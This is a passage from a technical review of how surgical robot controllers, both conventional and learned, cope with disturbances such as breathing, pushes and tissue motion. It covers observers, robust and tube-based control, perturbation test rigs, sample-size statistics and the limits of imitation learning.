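without anyone having to measure acceleration. This is the follower's equation again, with the disturbance in place of the tissue. A higher $L$ gives a faster estimate, and a rapidly changing force still leaves the estimate behind. In the convergence results that Li relies on, the estimation error vanishes if the disturbance hardly changes, and stays bounded if the disturbance changes at a bounded rate.

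In a simulation, a one-second push of up to 2 newtons moved the arm by as much as 14 cm without the observer and less than 0.5 cm with it. The 14 cm figure is larger than it would be on a typical surgical robot because the arm's stiffness was set very low. When a person pushed the real arm, the observer again kept the displacement small. In another hardware test, adding a 23-gram magnet while the arm traced a circle caused only a brief wobble.

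An observer estimates the sum of all these forces and cannot separate a harmful push from a useful one. If the surgeon tries to move the arthroscope by hand, the arm resists. Li therefore freezes the estimate while the surgeon moves the camera and resumes it afterwards, but has not proved that this switching is stable. The observer also creates a hazard when a tool touches tissue, because it includes the tissue's resistance in $d$ and cancels it, so the tool presses harder to reach the commanded position.

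Force control targets force instead of position. *Learning-Based Force Control of a Surgical Robot for Tool-Soft Tissue Interaction* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) combined ordinary feedback with a neural network and a compensator for the remaining errors, and reported good tracking on a robot prototype.

### Neural networks that learn what the model leaves out

The networks in such controllers are small and differ from a policy trained on demonstrations. A typical one is a radial basis function network, which adds up bell-shaped curves:

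$$\hat{f}(x) = \sum_j w_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x - c_j\|^2}{2b_j^2}\right)$$

Each curve has a centre $c_j$ and a width $b_j$, and contributes only when the robot's state $x$ is near the centre. The controller adjusts the weights $w_j$ while the robot works, in proportion to the current error. If the tool keeps sagging in one part of its range, the weights for that part change until the network supplies the missing force. This method needs no training set, but it can begin to correct an error only after the error has occurred.

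Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Reconstructed RBFNN-DOB for FJR Trajectory Control with External Disturbances*, combined a radial basis function neural network with a disturbance observer. They tested it on a laboratory arm with a single springy joint, which is not a surgical robot but has some of the flexibility of a cable drive. Against an irregular mixture of vibrations, their controller kept the deviation below 0.087 degrees, while a network without the observer let it reach 0.8 degrees. Their proof assumes that the disturbance changes slowly and never exceeds some maximum. The controller works without a value for this maximum, but one is needed to calculate how large the error might become. They also warn that an extreme disturbance could demand more torque than the motor can supply, a limit the proof does not account for.

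Su and colleagues applied the same type of network to the moving incision in keyhole surgery. A conventional controller moves two seven-jointed arms so that each shaft passes through its incision. The network receives the tip's position and learns a correction from the error in that position. They moved the two incisions using the recorded motion of markers on a person's abdomen, and had the tips trace five 5 mm wide shapes that resemble suturing and knot-tying movements.

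The network lowered the typical tip error on every shape, and the team concludes that it meets a 1 mm requirement. It reduced the error at the incision only slightly. All of this evidence comes from simulation, which left out inertia and contact forces. The simulated shaft therefore presumably could not bend against the abdominal wall, although the team built the controller because of such bending. A 1 mm tolerance is also loose for a movement 5 mm across. The paper gives no proof of stability, so its results cover only the recorded breathing and those five shapes.

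Two groups have handled a moving incision on real robots without machine learning. *Autonomous Laparoscope Control through Unified Mechanics-Based Representation of Multimodal Intraoperative Information* (2026) describes the simpler method, in which a camera robot shifts its pivot when the force at the incision exceeds 5 newtons. In tests on a physical training box that the researchers pushed sideways, this reduced the sustained force on the wall. *RCM Constraint-Consistent Dynamic Control in Surgical Robots* (2025) describes a controller that calculates how to keep the shaft on a moving entry point. When people pushed and pulled on the arm, the errors at the tip and the pivot rose slightly, although in theory neither should have changed.

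### Designing for the worst case

A designer who cannot predict a disturbance may still be able to limit its size. The property to aim for is input-to-state stability, which means that a bounded disturbance produces a bounded error. In general form,

$$|e(t)| \le \beta\big(|e(0)|,\,t\big) + \gamma\big(\sup |d|\big)$$

where $e$ is the error and $\sup |d|$ the largest size that the disturbance reaches. The term $\beta$ covers the initial error and dies away with time. The term $\gamma$ is zero without a disturbance and grows with its size. For the simple follower without delay, the disturbance is the tissue's speed, and the formula becomes

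$$|e(t)| \le e^{-kt}\,|e(0)| + \frac{\sup |\dot{r}|}{k}$$

With $k = 10$ and tissue that never moves faster than 5 mm per second, the error settles to 0.5 mm or less, whatever the pattern of motion. A safety argument needs the size of this bound as well as input-to-state stability, because a controller with a 5 cm bound would also meet the definition of stability.

Robust control builds such limits into the design. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), a survey, defines it as control that guarantees stability for disturbances within a bound that the designer specifies in advance. One branch, H-infinity control, looks for the controller that gives the smallest worst-case ratio $\gamma$ between the size of the error and the size of the disturbance. Size here means the square root of the signal's energy, which is its square added up over time, so the energies themselves obey

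$$\int e^2\,dt \le \gamma^2 \int d^2\,dt$$

The delayed follower with $k = 3.4$ amplified the heartbeat motion by a factor of 1.6. An H-infinity design is meant to reduce the largest such amplification across all frequencies, usually by allowing a larger error at other frequencies, such as that of breathing.

Tube methods add limits on where the robot may go. They build on model predictive control, in which the controller repeatedly plans a short sequence of actions with a model, carries out the beginning and plans again. In the tube version, a feedback term holds the robot near the plan. *Smooth Computation without Input Delay* (2024) writes the command to a robot arm as

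$$u = v + K\,(x - x^*)$$

where $v$ is the planned command, $x^*$ the planned state and $K$ the feedback gain. If feedback can always keep the robot within 0.5 mm of the plan, the planner only has to keep the plan 0.5 mm further from every forbidden region. The real path then stays inside a tube around the planned one. That controller also calculates its next plan in advance, from the region where it expects the arm to be, so that the arm need not wait for the computation. Sun, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Robust MPC for tracking of nonholonomic robots with additive disturbances*, used a tube to control wheeled robots, again on the assumption that the disturbance is bounded.

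### A learned controller inside a tube

Jabari, Botta and colleagues (2025) combined a tube with reinforcement learning in *A Safe, high-precision reinforcement learning-based optimal control of surgical continuum robots*. A continuum robot has no rigid links and bends along its whole length, which could help it reach through the body's natural openings. Theirs has two bending sections, each 30 cm long. The controller's task is to make the two bending angles follow a desired path, but its output is the force on the sections.

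The tube here is a pair of limits on the angle error that narrow with time. At each moment the controller calculates how far across the tube the error lies, as a fraction $\varepsilon$ between 0 at one wall and 1 at the other, and converts it to

$$z = \ln\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{1 - \varepsilon}\right)$$

As the error approaches either wall of the tube, $z$ tends to infinity, so a controller that keeps $z$ finite also keeps the error inside the tube. The designers therefore do not need to solve a constrained planning problem or use control barrier functions, which limit how fast a robot may approach a forbidden state.

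The learning part has two networks of five neurons each, a critic and an actor. The critic estimates the eventual penalty for the present error and effort, and the actor adjusts the force to reduce it. Both learn during the movement. A separate term uses the robot's equations to cancel its known dynamics.

In simulation, this controller settled the error in about 0.2 seconds with about half the effort of another group's controller, which took 0.75 seconds. Of the two, only this controller kept the error inside the tube when the desired path jumped. When the team doubled the chosen settling time, the robot settled in about 0.4 seconds.

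Jabari and colleagues present the controller as robust to disturbances and uncertainty, but neither the proof nor the tests show this. The robot's equations contain no disturbance term, and the cancelling term uses those equations as if they were exact. None of the three test cases includes a push, a payload or a wrong parameter, and the team did not test the controller on hardware.

The controller's gain and the width of its tube would both matter on a real robot. To meet its deadline, the controller multiplies part of the error by a gain of $\sigma/(T_p - t)$, where $T_p$ is the deadline and $\sigma$ is a constant. This gain rises without limit as the deadline approaches, but any delay limits how high the gain can go before the loop becomes unstable. With the published settings, the tube shrinks to 0.005 radians (about 0.3 degrees) either side of the target. If a bump bends a section further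 than that, $\varepsilon$ falls outside the range from 0 to 1, so the logarithm and the control law are undefined. The tube also limits angles, not distance from tissue, so errors of 0.005 radians in both sections could still put the tip about 3 mm off target when the robot is nearly straight.

### Predicting the next breath

If a motion repeats, the controller can start moving before the gap appears. It adds the predicted speed of the tissue, $\hat{\dot{r}}$, to the feedback:

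$$\dot{x} = k\,(r - x) + \hat{\dot{r}}$$

The error then depends only on the part of the speed that the prediction misses. With $k = 10$ and no delay, a prediction that captures 90 per cent of the motion reduces the 1.6 mm breathing error to 0.16 mm, without any increase in gain.

*Localising under the drape* (2025) predicts breathing for a surgical drill by fitting a sum of three harmonics to the last 15 seconds of motion:

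$$z(t) = a_0 + \sum_{n=1}^{3}\big(a_n\cos n\omega_0 t + b_n \sin n\omega_0 t\big)$$

The first harmonic gives the breathing rate. The other two let the curve rise and fall at different speeds, as real breaths do.

*Preview-Based Relative-Motion Control of an Insertion Tool for Neural-Thread Placement* (2026) uses a similar predictor to insert fine threads into a pulsating brain, and proves input-to-state stability assuming the disturbance is a sum of harmonics. According to the paper, a motion model learned from demonstrations would be more flexible but would lack this guarantee. The paper also cites earlier work that cancelled 87 per cent of breathing motion and 79 per cent of heartbeat motion, and a neural network that predicted retinal movement well enough for a needle to follow it to within 16.4 micrometres.

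Prediction can also cause errors. If the patient stops breathing while the predictor keeps running, the tool swings by 1.6 mm in stationary tissue, the same error that plain feedback would have left during normal breathing. Because the predictor is fitted to 15 seconds of history, the old pattern may take as long as several normal breaths to fade.

### Waiting for the quiet part of a breath

Gating means acting only when the tissue is nearly still, which reduces the need to follow its motion. Huang and colleagues use it for lung biopsies inside a CT scanner. Doctors normally ask patients to hold their breath while the needle goes in, but many who need a biopsy have lung disease and find this difficult.

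A spring-loaded sensor rests on the chest and measures its movement. Readings lag the movement by about 300 milliseconds, so the system has to forecast the movement. It records a minute of breathing, fits harmonics to it and updates the fit with an extended Kalman filter, which predicts each new reading and corrects its estimates by part of the prediction error. In tests with recorded breathing, the mean error was 0.165 mm for the forecasts and 0.235 mm for the delayed readings.

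The filter estimates both the breathing rate and the timing of the curve, and the team notes that an error in one can hide an error in the other. This fault is easy to miss because the filter can match every current reading and still forecast at the wrong rate. The team therefore keeps the estimated rate within 10 per cent of the value measured at the start.

The needle advances only if the forecast puts the chest in the lowest 15 per cent of its travel, at the end of an exhalation, and the forecast's standard deviation is below 0.5 mm. In the team's recordings of eight volunteers, the chest moved by about 5 mm, so the skin moves by no more than about 0.75 mm inside that window. If the chest moved as a sine wave, it would spend a quarter of each breath there. Between advances the needle goes slack and moves with the body.

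On a test bench with a moving silicone skin, the needle reached its 40 mm depth in all five trials, taking three or four steps and an average of 14.4 seconds. It never advanced outside the permitted window. The bench moved along one line and had no lung or tumour, so the trials tested the timing but not whether the needle would hit its target. Skin motion is only a proxy for motion inside the body, as the breathing liver phantom of Cordón-Avila and colleagues also showed.

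Huang and colleagues also tested what happens when breathing changes. The filter compares each prediction error with the expected size of error, and a run of large errors triggers an alarm. Sudden changes in breathing depth or rate triggered it within 0.17 to 0.23 seconds, and a slowly wandering rate triggered it after 2.3 seconds. If the alarm is triggered during an insertion, the system lets the needle go slack. But the team's target for hiccups and sneezes was 5 milliseconds, because the chest moves within 20 to 35 milliseconds. With the present sensor, a sneeze would move the chest before the system released the needle.

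### When the disturbance exceeds the bound

| Controller | What its result depends on | If that fails | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast feedback, Vossel and colleagues | Target speed of 18 mm/s or less for 0.5 mm accuracy | Error grows with speed | Hardware, with target motion added in software |
| Disturbance observer, Li | Force that changes at a bounded rate | Estimate lags and the arm is displaced | Simulation and hardware |
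| Network with observer, Li and colleagues | Bounded, slowly changing disturbance and enough torque | Motor may saturate | Simulation and non-surgical hardware |
| Network for moving incisions, Su and colleagues | Breathing like the recordings; no proof | Unknown | Simulation |
| Reinforcement learning in a tube, Jabari and colleagues | Exact model and an error inside the tube | Control law is undefined | Simulation |
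| Gated needle, Huang and colleagues | Breathing close to its recent pattern | Alarm after about 0.2 s, or over 2 s for slow drift | Bench with artificial skin |

A bound can fail gradually or all at once. In the simple follower, doubling the tissue's speed predictably doubles the largest possible error, but only while the motors can deliver the speed that the equation requires. If the tool can move at no more than 20 mm a second and a jolt moves the tissue away at 50 mm a second for a fifth of a second, the gap grows by 6 mm, whatever the value of $k$. A tube planner may fail more abruptly, because once the robot is outside the tube, there may be no plan that satisfies all the limits. The designers have to decide beforehand what the robot does in that case.

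Choosing a larger bound from the start widens the tube and can make close work impossible. With $k = 10$, a tube that allows for tissue moving at 5 mm a second is 0.5 mm wide on each side. One that allows for 50 mm a second is 5 mm wide on each side, and a robot that had to stay 5 mm from every vessel could not clip an artery or dissect along one. For close work, it is more practical to set the bound for ordinary breathing and have the robot stop or withdraw when a larger disturbance occurs, which requires it to detect the change in time.

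## How learned controllers are tested on rigs that disturb them

Engineers can often use a conventional controller's equations to calculate how large a disturbance it will withstand. This is rarely possible for a learned policy, so researchers have to disturb it and measure the result. They do this with a perturbation rig, a test bench that moves the target or the robot, or pushes on the robot, in a measured and repeatable way.

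### The parts of a rig

The moving part is usually a motorised stage. *SPRK* (Patel, Krishnan and colleagues, 2017) describes one small enough to fit under the camera of a da Vinci Research Kit. It is a Stewart platform, a plate on six motor-driven rods that moves along and rotates about three axes. It can move up to 12.7 mm in either direction, tilt up to 15 degrees and repeat a movement 1.5 times a second, which is fast enough to reproduce the rhythm of breathing or a heart rate of 90 beats per minute. Its parts cost about $250, while industrial platforms cost over $20,000 without the controller.

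Many tests need fewer than six axes. In *Deep Learning-Enhanced Robotic Subretinal Injection with Real-Time Retinal Motion Compensation*, Wu, Esfandiari and colleagues (2025) put pig eyes on a stage that moves along one line, towards and away from the needle. Other rigs move the robot and leave the target still. In *A Robotic Experimental Setup with a Stewart Platform*, Cetin, Tugal and colleagues (2022) mounted a whole robot arm on a platform to imitate an arm on a drifting underwater vehicle.

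The phantom sits on the stage. It may be a sheet of gauze, a silicone block or an organ from a butcher, and it should be easy to replace because each cutting trial destroys it.

The rig also needs a way to measure true position without relying on the controller's sensors or the platform's. Patel and colleagues give their platform's root-mean-square (RMS) error as 1.22, 1.07 and 0.20 mm along its three axes, but they calculated these figures from encoders in the platform's motors, which would not detect any play in the rods. If a test treats the platform's commanded position as its true position, a robot with a real RMS error of 1 mm would appear to have an RMS error of about 1.6 mm along the first axis, assuming the two errors are independent.

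Last comes the disturbance signal. A step moves the target to a new place and leaves it there, which shows how long the controller takes to recover. A sinusoid repeats at one frequency, and a frequency sweep speeds the same movement up until the controller can no longer follow. A recording replays the motion of a real patient. Patel and colleagues also programmed an artificial breath,

$$y(t) = \frac{2A}{e - 1/e}\left(e^{\sin \omega t} - \frac{1}{e}\right)$$

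which travels between 0 and $2A$ but spends 64 per cent of each cycle in the lower half, much as the chest rests after breathing out.

A controller that copes with sinusoidal motion may still fail when the test platform replays recorded motion. Cetin and colleagues had three conventional controllers press a tool against a pipe with a force of 2 newtons. All three kept contact while the platform moved sinusoidally, but two lost contact when it replayed the motion of a real underwater vehicle that had occasionally been pushed.

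The duration of a disturbance also matters, because a policy can recover from a brief push after it ends but must counter a persistent one while it lasts. *Knocked Off Course* (2026), a study of vision-language-action models on mobile robots, contrasts its persistent disturbance with an earlier test that applied a force for only a few steps at a time.

### What to measure

If the rig records the distance $e_i$ between tool and target at $N$ moments, the two usual summaries are

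$$e_{\text{RMS}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad e_{\text{peak}} = \max_i |e_i|$$

The RMS error describes typical performance, while the peak error is more relevant to injury. Wu and colleagues report both for a robot that injects fluid under the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. With the needle hovering above a moving pig retina, the RMS error was 16.4 micrometres and the peak 43.5. Once the needle was inside, the RMS error rose to 36 micrometres and the peak to 200. The team puts the retina's thickness at between 100 and 570 micrometres, so a 200-micrometre error could take the needle through a thin part. They report that the needle shifts the tissue and hides part of the image, two difficulties that arise only after insertion.

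Recovery time runs from the start of a disturbance until the error returns to within a stated tolerance and stays there. Measuring contact force requires a force sensor, preferably one that also records short peaks. Task success is the share of runs that meet a criterion fixed in advance.

*Constraint Estimation and Derivative-Free Recovery for Robot Learning from Demonstrations* (Lee, Laskey and colleagues, 2018) tested a da Vinci robot that followed a red line on gauze while a Stewart platform shook the gauze at random. The robot used a policy learned from more than 50 undisturbed demonstrations. A run counted as a collision if the tool strayed more than 4 mm from the line, as completed if it followed at least 40 mm of line without straying, and otherwise as halted. The policy alone completed 24 per cent of runs and collided in the other 76 per cent. With an added layer that steered the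 robot back towards familiar states or stopped it, 52 per cent of runs were completed, 36 per cent halted and 12 per cent collided. A success rate alone would show the rise in completions but not the larger fall in collisions. The percentages would fit 25 runs with the layer and 25 without, but the paper does not give the number, so it is hard to say how precise the results are.

*EmbodiedUS-FS* (2026) tests an ultrasound robot under patient motion, varying contact and target drift. It calculates the recovery rate only from runs in which the robot began a recovery process, which excludes runs in which the robot never detected the disturbance. The rate is therefore meaningful only alongside the overall completion rate, which the paper also reports.

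### A grasping policy under five disturbances

Lin and colleagues have run the fullest set of disturbance tests on a learned surgical policy, which controls their grasping system, GASv2. They trained the policy entirely in simulation by reinforcement learning. It practised on the output of a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will change after each action.

On the real robot, a person clicks on the gripper and the target in the first image, and software then tracks both. An ordinary feedback controller brings the gripper close to the target, and the learned policy takes over for the last stretch, adjusting the position slightly about once a second. A run ends when the jaws first close. It succeeds if the gripper still holds the object after rising 30 mm.

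The team placed objects on a 10 cm silicone square and ran each disturbance 20 times.

| Condition | Successful runs | Was it in the training? |
|---|---|---|
| Needle, undisturbed | 14 of 20 (70%) | Yes |
| Printed surgical scenes as background | 13 of 20 (65%) | No |
| Target moving back and forth within 2 cm on a motorised rotating platform | 11 of 20 (55%) | Not among the listed variations |
| Errors in the camera's calibrated position | 13 of 20 (65%) | Yes, the same range |
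| Errors in the gripper's commanded position | 12 of 20 (60%) | Yes, the same range |
| Blur, noise and gaps in the image | 12 of 20 (60%) | Yes, the same range |

Of the 100 disturbed runs, 61 succeeded. The paper reports this as a drop of 9 points, compared with undisturbed runs using the needle. The drop is 14 points compared with the 75 per cent success rate across all three undisturbed objects. The 9-point figure is the right one if the disturbed runs also used the needle.

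Three of the five disturbances repeated variations from the policy's training. These tests show that the training carried over from simulation to a real robot, but they provide little evidence about unmodelled disturbances. In simulation, moving the camera within its training range did not lower the success rate, which was 56.8 per cent with the movement and 53.8 per cent without it. The printed backgrounds were new, but little of the background reaches the policy because the tracking software first isolates the gripper and the target.

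The rotating platform is therefore the only real test of an unfamiliar physical disturbance, and it produced the lowest score. Lin and colleagues give the range of the movement but not its speed. Speed is critical for a policy that acts once a second, because a target moving at 5 mm a second travels 5 mm between commands.

Even this result is uncertain. If the platform made no difference, a gap of three or more successes between two sets of 20 runs would still arise by chance about half the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true drop in the success rate from 70 to 55 per cent, the team would have needed about 160 runs in each set.

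When some of the tests were repeated on a pig's stomach, the policy picked up a needle in 13 of 20 runs. It also succeeded in 13 of 20 after the stomach was turned and deformed, and in 11 of 20 with the needle either partly stuck in the tissue or partly covered by blood. The blood lay in a still pool, whereas blood from a cut vessel would flow and spread during a run.

No conventional controller faced the same disturbances, so the scores do not show whether learning helped. In the undisturbed tests, the success rate fell from 75 to 22.5 per cent when the team removed the conventional part of GASv2, which suggests that this part matters a great deal. A failed run also means only a missed grasp, so a gripper that closed on nothing would score the same as one that pinched the stomach.

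### A breathing liver and a sliding abdomen

Two rigs with more conventional controllers provided measurements that the grasping study lacked. In the breathing liver phantom of Cordón-Avila and colleagues, compressed air moved a cart in two directions. The cart carried a silicone liver containing a lead ball, 3 mm across, that represented the tumour. A polynomial fitted to 30 seconds of data estimated the ball's position from the external tracker's readings, and X-ray video independently showed its actual position.

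With both measurements, the team could trace the needle's 7.4 mm error. The motion model's estimates on that axis were off by only 1.2 mm during regular breathing, so most of the error came from the robot's response to them. A test of the motion model alone would have missed this.

The phantom stopped moving for the insertion, as if the patient were holding a breath, and a person drove the needle in by remote control. Over five insertions, the needle missed the ball by a mean of 8.9 mm. The first three, at one target position, missed by 9.9, 11.8 and 16.6 mm. After the team moved the ball and retrained the model, the other two missed by 4.8 and 1.4 mm. Five insertions are too few to explain the difference, but errors in the set-up seem to have carried over from one run to the next. None of the insertions was into moving tissue.

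To measure the force between their pivoting camera holder and the incision, Fontúrbel and colleagues mounted a laparoscopic trainer (a box with holes that surgeons practise on) on 3D-printed rails. They slid it sideways to imitate a moving abdominal wall. The box's wall had a stiffness of 3 newtons per millimetre, so a 3 mm shift produced a force of 9 newtons. The controller reduced this to 2 newtons, the team's limit for safe contact, in 0.32 seconds and to within 0.2 newtons in 0.7 seconds, so the stricter tolerance more than doubled the recovery time.

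They also staged an accident by shoving the trainer 10 mm. A holder that did not yield would have pressed on the wall with about 30 newtons. The measured peak was 10.3 newtons, and 0.24 seconds later the force was back at 2 newtons. The paper gives the speed of the shove as 10 metres a second, presumably a misprint for millimetres. This uncertainty matters because a slower shove gives the controller more time to yield, which lowers the peak.

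In a further test, the team gave the controller a wrong depth for the incision while the camera moved. The force stayed within 0.13 newtons 95 per cent of the time with the right depth, and within 0.6 newtons with an error of 5 cm. None of these tests involved a learned policy, but the figures would be a good benchmark for one that moved the same camera on the same rails.

### How many runs are enough

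Suppose a policy has a true failure rate $p$ and the runs are independent. The chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper limit is the failure rate at which such a streak would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
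| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

SRT-H succeeded on all eight gallbladders, but at 95% confidence this result is compatible with a policy that fails on almost one in three. When the number of trials $n$ is large, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$ with no failures and about $4.7/n$ with one.

These numbers are hard to reach on a physical rig. In *Using Intermittent Synchronization to Compensate for Rhythmic Body Motion* (2017), Patel's group had a robot cut a 5 cm line in moving gauze, and their most reliable method took about three minutes per cut. Three thousand such cuts would take 150 hours, not counting the time to replace the gauze.

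Small samples can also produce odd patterns. *Direct Action-Manifold Modeling for Efficient and Robust Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes a robot that wipes a vase while a person pulls it sideways through a force gauge, letting go at 50 newtons. The basic policy finished 3 of 9 runs with three pulls and 4 of 9 with 30 pulls. More pulling is unlikely to have helped, so the difference of one run is probably noise. An improved version of the policy finished 7 of 9 runs with three pulls, but a difference that large from the basic policy's 3 of 9 would arise by chance about 15 per cent of the time if the two policies were equally good.

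The formula assumes that future disturbances come from the same source as those in the test. *SurgVIL* (2026) shows why this assumption matters. An ACT policy succeeded in 17 of 20 runs at a needle task on a practice suture pad, but in only 1 of 20 on pig tissue. More runs on the pad would have made the estimate for the pad more precise without showing how the policy would perform on tissue.

Treating the runs as independent is also a strong assumption. Twenty runs on one phantom with one instrument share any quirks of that phantom and instrument, just as the liver insertions seem to have shared their set-up errors. Testing ten instruments twice each would reveal more about cable wear than testing one instrument 20 times.

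Simulation is cheaper and allows more runs. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) describes a learned simulator that generates video of the predicted results of the robot's actions. Its developers ran several policies ten times per task in the simulator and ten times on a real da Vinci, starting from the same camera image, and compared the success rates. A simulator that ranks policies correctly could help researchers choose which one to test on a rig. But ten real runs per task are too few to confirm that the simulator can predict a failure rate of one in a thousand.

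### What a rig leaves out

A motion stage moves its phantom as one block, whereas some parts of a living liver travel almost three times as far as others with each breath. Silicone does not bleed or swell, and an organ from a butcher has no blood pressure, so a nick that would fill the camera's view with blood in a patient causes no bleeding on the rig.

*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) reports tests of one policy design, first on a rig and then in live animals. On the rig, the instruments never strained against their entry points. After retraining on recordings from live rabbits, the robot removed the appendix in three of four rabbits, sharing control with a surgeon. The network meant to recognise the current stage of the operation did not transfer to the animals. It agreed with the surgeon on only 24.6 per cent of control steps, so the surgeon had to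 supply the stage instead. The paper attributes this to a change of endoscope. Testing a different endoscope on the rig could have revealed the problem.

Developers can use held-out recordings to test a policy against known kinds of disturbance. They never use these recordings for training or tuning, and they run the finished policy on them only once. The recordings should come from different patients and cover the whole clinical range. Wu and colleagues tested 8, 9 and 10 breaths a minute, although they cite rates from 6.4 to 19.5 for patients under anaesthetic. They argue that success at a higher rate implies success at lower ones. That may be right, but rates above 10 remain untested.

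Random disturbances can easily miss a rare weakness. For example, a 30-second grasp might fail only if a jolt comes in the half second when the jaws close. If each of 20 runs includes one jolt at a random moment, there is about a 71 per cent chance that every jolt misses that half second. In a worst-case search, an algorithm looks for such weaknesses by varying the size, direction and timing of the jolt, keeping the variations that bring the policy closest to failure, and varying those again. The result is the smallest disturbance found that makes the policy fail. It does not show how often such a disturbance occurs in patients, and a search that finds nothing may have been too short.

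Disturbances need to be tested in combination because their effects do not simply add up. Patel's group moved gauze along one axis, along three, and along three with rotation, keeping the total distance the same. The average cutting error was 0.5 mm on still gauze, 1.7 mm with movement along one axis, 3.9 mm along three and 4.4 mm with rotation added. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since five disturbances at three sizes each make 243 combinations, or 4,860 runs if each is tested 20 times. About a dozen well-chosen combinations can include every pair of settings at least once, which would catch a policy that handles blood and breathing separately but fails when they occur together.

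These tests include only disturbances that someone has thought of. They can reduce the number of surprises later on, but animal studies and safeguards during the operation are still needed to catch the rest.

### A protocol that finds the limit

A good protocol first tests a conventional controller on the same rig, with the same camera and signals. A baseline that makes no corrections is also useful, because it shows how much harm the disturbance does by itself. *Overcoming Imperfect Kinematics in Surgical Robotics Through Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Learning* includes one that replays a recorded path.

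A test of a learned predictor needs a fair baseline. Wu and colleagues compared their network, which predicts the position of the retina a quarter of a second ahead, with a sine wave fitted to 20 measurements. At four measurements a second, these cover 5 seconds, which is less than one breath at the rates tested. For the largest and fastest movement, the RMS error was 135 micrometres for the sine wave and 34 for the network. Always predicting the middle of that movement would have given an error of 106 micrometres, which is lower than the sine wave's.

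A tougher baseline would assume that the retina stays where it was last seen. For a sinusoid of amplitude $A$ and frequency $f$, the RMS error after a delay $\Delta$ is then

$$\sqrt{2}\,A\,\sin(\pi f \Delta)$$

or about 28 micrometres for the same movement, slightly better than the network. For the smallest and slowest movement it is 7.4 micrometres, against the network's 6.7. Noise in the images would increase the baseline's error, so the comparison is not exact. It does suggest that most of the network's apparent advantage came from a weak opponent.

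The next step is to raise one disturbance at a time until the controller fails. Patel's group did this with a robot that cut moving gauze only near the turning points of its motion, when the gauze was almost still. They had seen a heart surgeon use this strategy. With the gauze moving by 2.5 cm at 0.2 Hz, the robot finished all four cuts. It finished two of four when it tracked the motion continuously, and none when it ignored the motion. The group then reduced the movement to 0.5 cm and increased the frequency. The error was low up to 0.25 Hz and more than doubled at 0.3 Hz, and most cuts failed at 0.35 Hz.

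The error jumped between 15 and 18 breaths per minute and the method broke down at 21, figures an anaesthetist can compare with the ventilator's setting. Speed alone did not cause the failure, because the robot had coped with gauze whose top speed was more than three times higher, at 0.2 Hz. The group attributes the failure to variable delay, which made a cut hard to time. The delay varied by almost 0.6 seconds, about 12 per cent of a cycle at 0.2 Hz and 17 per cent at 0.3 Hz. The boundary therefore has to be defined by both the size and the frequency of the movement, with repeated runs close to it. Each point in this frequency test was a single run.

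| Study | Learned part | Conventional controller on the same rig | Raised until failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Grasping policy | Not under disturbance | No |
| Lee, Laskey and colleagues | Line-following policy | No, only the same policy with and without recovery | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Motion predictor | Yes, but a weak one | No, though errors grew with size and frequency |
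| Cordón-Avila and colleagues | Fitted motion model | No | No |
| Patel's group | None | Three compared | Yes, by frequency |

Only one of these studies found a failure boundary, and it did not test a learned policy. The studies of learned policies reported how often the policy succeeded at the chosen disturbance, so a surgeon could not tell from the published scores whether a deeper breath would make the policy fail. A report should state the largest disturbance at which the policy still met its criterion, the smallest at which it did not, the number of runs at each, and what the robot did when the policy failed.

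## Why demonstrations alone cannot guarantee recovery

A policy can copy every demonstration perfectly and still move the wrong way after a push. To see how, let $x$ be the gap in millimetres between a tool and its target, and let $a$ be the movement that the policy commands at each step:

$$x(t+1) = x(t) + a(t)$$

The expert halves the tool's offset from the target, $x$, at every step, so the expert's rule is $a = -0.5x$. If every demonstration starts on target and is undisturbed, $x$ and the expert's action both stay at 0, and the recording contains only zeros. A learner could fit that recording equally well with the rule $a = +0.1x$. If the tool is then pushed 5 mm off target, after ten steps the expert's rule brings it to 0.005 mm from the target, while the learner's rule leaves it 13 mm away and still moving outward.

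Any rule of the form $a = kx$ fits the undisturbed recordings, and a million more of them would not determine $k$, the feedback gain. Training will still produce some value of $k$, but that value comes from the network's design and its random starting weights rather than from the surgeon.

Real demonstrations are less clean than this because hands wobble and cables slip, and each correction gives some information about $k$. In practice, the value of these corrections depends on how far the recordings stray from the usual path, and in which directions. A gauze-tracing policy that Lee, Laskey and colleagues trained only on undisturbed demonstrations left the line in most runs once the gauze shook.

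### How small errors compound

Even without a push, a policy makes errors of its own. Suppose it picks a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, measured on the states that the expert visits. One wrong action may take the robot somewhere the expert never went, and the training data say nothing about how the policy will behave there. An error at step $t$ can therefore spoil all the steps that remain. Adding this up over a task of $T$ steps gives a total that grows with $T^2$. Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved the bound in 2010:

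$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Here $J$ is the expected total cost, with each step costing between 0 and 1, $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy and $\pi^*$ is the expert's. At 30 actions a second, a ten-second task has 300 steps. An error rate of one in a thousand then allows an extra cost equal to 90 steps at maximum cost. Some tasks do show this quadratic growth.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, reduced the growth to linear with a method called DAgger (dataset aggregation). It begins with ordinary behaviour cloning. The learned policy then drives the robot, mistakes included, and the expert says what the right action would have been in each state it reached. Those answers join the training data, the network trains again, and the cycle repeats. After enough rounds, the extra cost is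 at most about

$$u\,T\,\varepsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With $u = 5$, the 90 bad steps become 1.5. That assumes the error rate is still one in a thousand, and it may well be higher, because $\varepsilon$ now covers the states that the learner reaches and these are more varied.

DAgger would fix the failure in the worked example as soon as something moved the tool during a practice run. The expert would label a 5 mm gap with an action of −2.5 mm, and $a = +0.1x$ would no longer fit the data.

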